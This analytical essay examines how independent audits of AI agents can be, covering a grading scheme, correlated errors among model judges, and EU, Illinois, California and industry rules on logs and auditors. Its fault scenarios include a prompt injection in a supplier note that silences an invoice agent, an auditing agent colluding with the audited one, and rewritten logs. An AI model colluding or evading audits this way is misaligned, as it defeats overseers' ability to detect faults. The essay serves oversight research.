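Evidence at grade 1 can withstand tampering by the agent but not by the operator. Grade 2 exposes changes anyone makes to an entry after it reaches the log, and grade 3 is meant to rule out records the provider invented beforehand. All of this assumes that the hardware and the outside witness are sound.

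The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If the firm's internal audit team checks the invoice agent with a second agent that uses the same model family and tools and reads the provider's logs, the audit scores P = 1, E = 1 and S = 0. Its grade is therefore 0, the same as when an agent reviews itself. An audit by an outside firm that uses another vendor's model, a fixed-rule program and attested records scores (2, 3, 3), so its grade is 2. That audit would reach grade 3 only if a regulator or insurer appointed and paid the auditor.

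P and E cover familiar dependencies, such as who pays the auditor and who can edit its records. The substrate grade covers shared components, which contracts and signing keys don't show. An honest outside auditor may overlook a fault because its model has the same blind spot as the agent's. A person who repeats a check by hand shares none of the listed components with the agent, although people and models may still find the same things difficult.

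### The seven steps

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol has seven steps:

1. List the agents involved, including any that do the auditing, with their tools, credentials and memory.
2. Map who deploys, hosts, pays and can instruct each party, and set P.
3. Compare the components on both sides, and set S.
4. Grade each record that the opinion will rest on, and set E to the lowest of these grades.
5. Test how the audited agent behaves under attack, using a system at least one substrate grade away from it.
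6. Have a named person, never an AI system, decide on the opinion. This person must be able to withhold it.
7. Publish the opinion with all three grades, the overall grade and the minimum for that level of risk.

Each step leaves evidence that an outsider can check. For P, the evidence is contracts and payment records. For E, the outsider can regrade a sample of the records.

If either side withholds which model or tools it uses, the auditor can't receive more than S = 1, however different the two systems may be. Ghanem and Al-Bander summarize this rule as "unknown is not independent". Toraman's receipt draft also reports the relationship between two signers as unknown by default. This default is sensible because a vendor whose auditing product uses the same model as the audited agent has the most to gain from not disclosing it. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect vendors to object.

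The rule still relies on truthful disclosure, and even an honest list can be wrong about what was running. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules unloaded and gave no warning. Attesting the package would not have revealed this, so the list has to record the configuration in use at the time.

### Programs that fail together

The substrate grade adapts the idea of common-cause failure from reliability engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and a voting program accepts the majority's answer. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 inputs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million inputs.

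Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

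Six of the programs never failed, and the others each succeeded in more than 99 percent of tests. But at least two programs failed in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Every shared fault the researchers found involved both universities, although students at the same university might be expected to make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one fairly small program, and that N-version programming may still work, though less well than the theory predicts.

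In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, found no ambiguity behind the common faults in their experiment.

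Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, but a group of three that voted failed only 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. A second reviewer can therefore be worth having even if its errors are correlated with the first one's, though it would be a mistake to count it as fully independent.

### How much a correlated reviewer adds

Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the audited agent misses a fault, p<sub>B</sub> the probability that the auditor misses it, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is:

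Pr(both miss) = p<sub>A</sub>p<sub>B</sub> + ρ√[p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>) p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)]

The first term is the probability for independent reviewers, and the second is the extra probability from shared errors. If both miss faults at the same rate p, the formula becomes:

Pr(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose an auditor and the observer it checks each miss 10 percent of faults. If their errors are independent, 1 percent of faults escape both. That share rises to 5.5 percent at a correlation of 0.5 and to 10 percent at a correlation of 1, where the auditor catches no faults that the other observer missed.

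A related formula converts n correlated reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones. The variance of the average error of n reviewers is p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. For independent reviewers it is simply p(1 − p) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, the effective number of reviewers approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand reviewers count as no more than two independent ones. The derivation assumes that reviewers are about equally error-prone. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula applies directly to raw error rates only if the reviewers' errors have equal variance.

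In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation for nine language models from seven families. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander start from the rounded figure of two, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, since 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) is 1.99.

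The nine models' majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, but independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about 9 percent of items.

Using judges from different model families makes their errors less correlated, but not independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a preprint on labeling products for online shops, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. All of these judges evaluated text, and Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that applying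 such figures to audits of agents is still a hypothesis.

### Recomputing the internal audit

To connect the correlation to shared components, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each shared component c has some probability γ<sub>c</sub> of making both parties miss a given fault. If D is the set of shared components, the probability that at least one of them does so is:

γ = 1 − ∏<sub>c∈D</sub>(1 − γ<sub>c</sub>)

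For example, if a shared model causes 6 percent of faults to be missed by both and a shared tool causes 3 percent, γ is 1 − 0.94 × 0.97, or about 8.8 percent. When no shared component interferes, each party may still miss the fault independently, with probability q. Each party's total miss rate is then:

p = γ + (1 − γ)q

Reliability engineers call γ/p the beta factor. It is the share of a reviewer's misses that have a common cause. The correlation follows from the same quantities:

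ρ = γ(1 − q)/p

Ghanem and Al-Bander set p at 10 percent and the beta factor for a same-family auditor at 90 percent. Out of 1,000 faults, the agent misses 100. Shared components cause 90 of these misses, and the auditor misses those faults too. The other 10 misses have causes specific to the agent, and the auditor has about a 1.1 percent chance of missing each of those faults, so it catches an average of 9.9 of the agent's 100 misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that an internal team reports only 60 percent of what it finds, so the audit reports 5.9 percent of the agent's misses.

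The proposal applies the model to an agent that checks purchase orders, invoices and deliveries. The agent may face four kinds of fault: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that stops it from raising an alarm, a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, an operator who rewrites the log, and an auditing agent that secretly coordinates with the audited one. In the table, the worst case is the fault that the audit is least likely to reveal.

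| Audit | P, S, E | Overall grade | Average over four faults | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, separate components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
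| Proposed minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| External firm, separate components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 83.7% | 77.3% |

The internal team's 5.9 percent figure applies to the hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice. The team's worst case is zero because, in the model, provider-controlled logs leave no usable evidence of the other two faults.

The external firm that uses the audited agent's model family surfaces 8.9 percent in the worst case, compared with 77.3 percent for the firm that uses separate components. Both firms have the same principal grade and are assumed to report 90 percent of what they find. Their evidence grades differ, but this doesn't affect the results for these four faults. The gap comes from the assumption that separate components reduce the shared part of the auditor's misses from 90 percent to 5 percent. A buyer who pays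 for an outside auditor without asking which model it uses may therefore gain little.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from parameters they declared, without measuring a deployed agent or a real audit. When they vary the beta factor from 80 to 95 percent and the reporting rate from 40 to 80 percent, the internal team's 5.9 percent ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. Even that range may be too narrow. A beta factor of 90 percent implies a correlation of about 0.89, far above the 0.53 that *SynthAVE* reports within model families. At 0.53, the same-family auditor would catch about 42 percent of the agent's misses, and the internal team would surface about 25 percent. The *SynthAVE* correlation comes from labeling products, so these figures aren't estimates for audits, but they show how much the result depends on the assumed beta factor.

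The 77.3 percent also depends on the fixed-rule program helping with every kind of fault. Such a program can match an invoice against an order, but it can't recognize every hidden instruction. If it helps only with the faults it can check, the external firm's worst case falls to 45.8 percent, the same as the high-risk minimum.

The model also excludes any testing by the human team. An internal auditor who compares the payments with the bank's ledger might find the duplicate invoice whichever AI model the second agent uses. The model doesn't penalize false alarms either, so an auditor that flagged everything would appear perfect. Ghanem and Al-Bander now want reports to include the auditor's false-alarm rate where someone has measured it. The rate matters, as Gemini's many false alarms in the *Hearsay* experiment show.

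### Whether more reviewers can help

According to the model, adding auditors with the same components soon stops helping. With k such auditors, a fault escapes with probability γ + (1 − γ)q<sup>k</sup>, which can't fall below γ. When auditors share the agent's model family, at least 9 percent of faults escape, however many auditors there are.

Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, objected that the correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't establish such a floor. Reviewers may miss the same faults because some faults are harder than others, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, even if no fault is impossible to find. The revised preprint compares the two explanations at a miss rate of 10 percent and a correlation of about 0.44. If shared components cause the correlation, nine reviewers all miss the same 4.64 percent of faults. If differences in difficulty cause it, they all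 miss the same 0.94 percent. The two explanations give the same results for one or two reviewers, so researchers would need panels of at least three to tell them apart.

Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the objection and now treat the calculated floors as upper limits. Some floor will still exist if, for instance, one hidden instruction deceives every model in a family. But nobody has measured how often that happens in audits.

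### Authentic evidence about part of the events

Like Nian and colleagues' scale, the evidence grade measures integrity but not completeness. The revised preprint gives an example from Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure. Certisyn made 4,734 observations of 3,413 public web addresses and hashed what it received. It excluded 82 addresses because the readings might have been incomplete. At 74 of them, the response was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most the program would read. The other eight exceeded that limit after decompression.

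A hash of such a response is correct, but it covers only the part that the program read. Someone could change the rest of the page without changing the hash. Signing the hash, placing it in a witnessed log or computing it on attested hardware would not help, because no one altered the record. The same thing could happen if a firm exported its agent's log with a program that stopped after 10,000 entries.

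Certisyn measured its own systems, which Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade as self-review. The company had little reason to invent incomplete readings, so its examples are believable, but they don't show how often other providers have this problem.

Following a proposal by Joel Hillier of Certisyn, Ghanem and Al-Bander now require a declaration of scope for each record that an opinion rests on. The declaration states whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the observer excluded and why. They keep this separate from the evidence grade because a record's completeness doesn't determine whether it has been altered or attested. If a record's scope is unknown, the auditor can't draw conclusions from it about anything beyond its contents.

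This is a useful addition, but the firm could still declare that a log contains all payments from one bank account and not mention a second account.

### Does the lowest grade work?

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest grade as the overall grade because an attacker can choose whichever fault the audit is least able to detect. An average would count strengths that don't help against that fault. For example, the regulator's auditor in the table has top grades for control and components, but an operator can still defeat the audit by rewriting the provider's log.

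The four numbers on each scale are only ranks, though, and a 1 for evidence is not necessarily equivalent to a 1 for control. Suppose the rubric split grade 0 for evidence into two levels and moved every higher level up by one. Provider-controlled logs would then get 2 instead of 1, and the regulator's audit would rise from grade 1 to grade 2 without any change to the audit itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the lowest score across three such scales depends on how the levels are numbered.

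Their own results show the same problem. Starting from (1, 1, 1), raising the evidence grade to 3 improves worst-case detection by 17.4 percentage points. Raising either of the other two grades to 3 does not improve it, because the provider's logs still contain no usable evidence of two of the faults. All of these audits have an overall grade of 1.

The revised preprint reports results for all 64 combinations of grades. Among pairs of combinations with different overall grades, the higher-graded audit does better in the worst case in 70.5 percent of pairs, the two tie in 24.2 percent, and the lower-graded audit does better in 5.4 percent. These results depend partly on the assumption that self-reviewers report none of what they find. If they report 20 percent, the number of pairs in which the lower-graded audit does better rises from 62 to 134.

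Ghanem and Al-Bander also compared using the lowest of the three grades with other ways of combining them. After they converted grades and worst-case detection to a common scale, the average overstated detection in 92.2 percent of combinations, the lowest grade in 26.6 percent, and the product of the three grades in 15.6 percent. The product was also slightly better at ranking the audits, but it understated detection in 34.4 percent of combinations, compared with 23.4 percent for the lowest grade. These results show that averaging is a poor choice, but they don't show that the lowest grade is the best one. Ghanem and Al-Bander now defend the lowest grade mainly because it is easy to read and identifies the weakest part of an audit.

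The proposed minimum grades for each level of risk have fared worse. An internal team with separate components and attested records fails the high-risk minimum because its principal grade is only 1. Yet in the model it finds 51.6 percent of faults in the worst case, compared with 45.8 percent for an audit that just meets that minimum and 50.9 percent for one that just meets the minimum for safety-critical systems, (3, 2, 3).

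The ranking also depends on which faults the model includes. None of the original four requires grade 3 evidence to detect. If the model adds a fault in which the provider invents records before committing them to the log, the worst-case chance of detection falls to zero for every audit with a lower evidence grade, including one that just meets the high-risk minimum. Only 12 of the 64 combinations then have any chance of detecting the worst fault.

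Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore call the minimum grades placeholders and want every audit to publish all three grades. To set better thresholds, they propose planting known faults in test agents, having auditors that share components to different degrees look for them, and measuring what the auditors miss.

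## What laws and voluntary commitments ask of logs and auditors

Legislators and AI companies have begun to set rules for logs and auditors without waiting for such tests. The main ones are the EU's AI Act, new laws in Illinois and California, a White House accord, and pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators. They can be compared by who writes the record, who keeps it, who chooses and pays the checker, and whether the checker can obtain a record that the developer didn't write.

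### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that the logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after it goes on the market, and let the companies that use it monitor its operation. The Act doesn't specify a format or particular fields.

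The system therefore writes its own record, using software that its provider designed. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they are separate companies and both hold a copy, neither can edit its copy without risking a mismatch. But both copies come from the same software, so an event the software never recorded will be missing from both. None of these articles appoints an auditor or requires a matching record from a bank, a mail server or any other outside party.

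Six months is also a short time to keep logs that might be needed in a dispute. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission website by the maker of a logging tool called Vaara, uses the hypothetical case of someone who needs a record eighteen months after the event. A company that kept its logs only for the six-month minimum could have deleted that record a year earlier, unless other rules required longer storage.

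The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed these duties. According to Zhao and colleagues, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Annex III covers uses such as credit scoring, screening job applicants and pricing insurance. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices doesn't resemble any of Help Net Security's examples, so Article 12 may not apply to its logs. A company that breaches the duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

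Two draft standards could supply details the Act leaves out. The European prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight, and the international ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems. Neither was complete when Help Net Security described them in spring 2026. In September, Zhao and colleagues wrote that standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging. None of the drafts they could read specified which records would settle a particular claim.

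### Whether Article 12 requires tamper-evident logs

Some developers of logging tools argue that Article 12 in effect requires logs that reveal tampering. A Help Net Security article points out that whoever controls the infrastructure where application logs are stored could edit them unnoticed. If a company can't show that this didn't happen, the log's "evidentiary value is zero", according to the article. It proposes signing each action with a key that the agent doesn't hold, chaining the signatures together, and storing the receipts where the agent can't reach them. In its view, any design of this kind would satisfy Article 12.

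*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* goes further and argues that the Act calls for records a stranger can verify, even where its text calls only for logs. It proposes that the verification program be written separately from the program that makes the receipts, so that nobody has to trust the maker's own tool. Numbered receipts and an end marker would expose gaps. If a record held receipts 0 and 2, for example, the verifier would report receipt 1 missing and reject the record.

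The more convincing reading of the EU AI Act is that it does not require tamper-evident logs. Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically, and Help Net Security concedes that the article does not contain the term "tamper-proof". An ordinary log can serve the article's three purposes as long as nobody disputes what the log contains. Legislators could have required signatures or outside storage but did not. Tamper evidence is good practice, and a future standard might require it, but a company with an unsigned log appears to comply with the current wording.

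Even an unsigned log has some value as evidence, because a company's own log is persuasive when it shows that the company's agent broke a rule.

Even if the broader interpretation prevailed, it would solve only part of the problem. The firm could still hold the signing key and use it to rewrite the chain, and neither design gives the checker a record from another party.

Both authors also build tools of the kind they recommend. The Help Net Security author is developing a signing project called Asqav. Vaara's maker publishes its formats and verifier openly and says they aren't a product, so the financial interest there is less clear. Both projects would still gain users if the authors' interpretation became widely accepted.

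### Illinois: an auditor hired by the developer

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, regulates auditors as well as developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The audit requirement covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

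These developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety. The law requires the results to be published, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

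Under the Illinois law, an auditor's independence depends on the financial ties between auditor and developer. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that neither may have a financial interest in the other beyond payment for the audit, and that this payment can't depend on the results.

An earlier version of the bill was less clear about who could conduct audits. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Legislators then clarified who could conduct an audit and what it should include. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments.

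The restriction on payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor and may prefer one that was lenient in other audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that in most outside audits of algorithms, the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. On their scale, such an auditor can receive at most grade 2 of 3 for independence from the audited party.

The auditor must also get the access reasonably necessary for the audit, which in practice will mostly mean access to the developer's own records. The audit concerns the developer's duties under the Act, so it won't settle what a customer's agent did in a particular case. A supplier disputing a €4,200 payment, for example, would still have to ask the bank.

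### California: a register of auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI audits on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside organizations can check whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up the registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law.

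AB 1405's test of independence is broader than Illinois's. An auditor must turn down an audit if a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" could reasonably be expected to compromise its independence or objectivity. A close friendship between the chief executives of the auditor and the audited company might therefore disqualify the auditor, even if no money changed hands.

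The auditor also may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit. An earlier version of the bill extended the ban on accepting a job to 12 months after the audit. In the summary of the final law, the ban covers only the audit period, so an auditor may be free to apply for a job once the audit ends. An auditor who hopes to work for the company could still be tempted to be lenient.

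The registry gives the state some power over auditors whom it neither chooses nor pays. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. Google can similarly remove a certificate log from its list. The state will also publish information that the auditors themselves provide, so an investigation may be the first real test of whether a declaration of independence is true. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the independence and reporting rules, but the state's accountancy board must investigate complaints about them that the state refers to it.

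These rules concern the auditor's interests and conduct but do not ensure that the evidence is independent. An auditor with no conflicts of interest could register, read only logs that the client wrote, and honestly report that the client had followed its policy.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers. Each company promises to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent committee of its board that receives their reports. The company hires the external auditor, and the other three layers are part of the company.

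The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as calling for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the clause doesn't explain what would make an auditor independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method.

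The auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". That could be hard to do from the company's own logs, because a monitor that misses a break-in probably won't log it. To learn about real attacks that the monitor missed, the auditor would need records from the systems attacked.

On 3 December, the companies told the White House that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then.

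A company that misses these dates breaks a public promise but no law. Crowell & Moring notes that the accord says only that codifying the steps may make sense "over time" and doesn't support immediate legislation. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would also provide for independent third-party evaluation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic had already pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an evaluator preparing for this kind of work, stood to benefit, but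 the July incident supports its argument.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The investigators of the July intrusion did not have this access.

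Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less independence. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier.

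Anthropic also says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is stricter than the accord's, but Anthropic decides who meets it. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. Some operational dependence also seems unavoidable if evaluators work on the company's hardware and read records in its systems.

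METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information, or the models' architecture. It may therefore be able to check how Anthropic monitors its models, but not what a customer's agent did with that customer's files.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. The published details support him. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models and training data. METR can set its own priorities, but its first assessment will cover only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

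Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing mistaken remarks, but it also gives OpenAI some control over one of the few sources that don't pass through its logs. For example, if an employee told Apollo that a monitoring log had been switched off for a day, Apollo would need other evidence or OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim.

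An embedded evaluator can still improve on the July investigation by searching the company's systems directly, within the agreed limits. If the company allowed it, the evaluator could also store a daily checkpoint of important logs elsewhere. But finding actions missing from the company's logs would require records from the systems the agents reached.

### The four questions side by side

The rules differ most in how they treat the checker. In the table, "the company" means the one under review.

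| Rule or commitment | Who writes the record | Who keeps it | Who chooses and pays the checker | Can the checker obtain a record the company didn't write? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | The AI system, using the provider's software | The provider and deployer, for at least six months | These articles don't provide for an auditor | These articles don't require one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly the company | Mostly the company | The company, but the fee can't depend on the results | The auditor gets reasonably necessary access, which will mostly be to the company's records |
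| California AB 1405 | The registry rules don't settle this | The registry rules don't settle this | The state registers auditors but doesn't choose or pay them | Registration doesn't give the auditor one |
| White House accord | The company, for its internal controls | The company | The company hires the auditor | The auditor clause doesn't provide for one |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Mostly the company | The company | The company chooses; Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence | Access is mainly to the company's systems; at OpenAI, Apollo can publish employees' accounts only under conditions |
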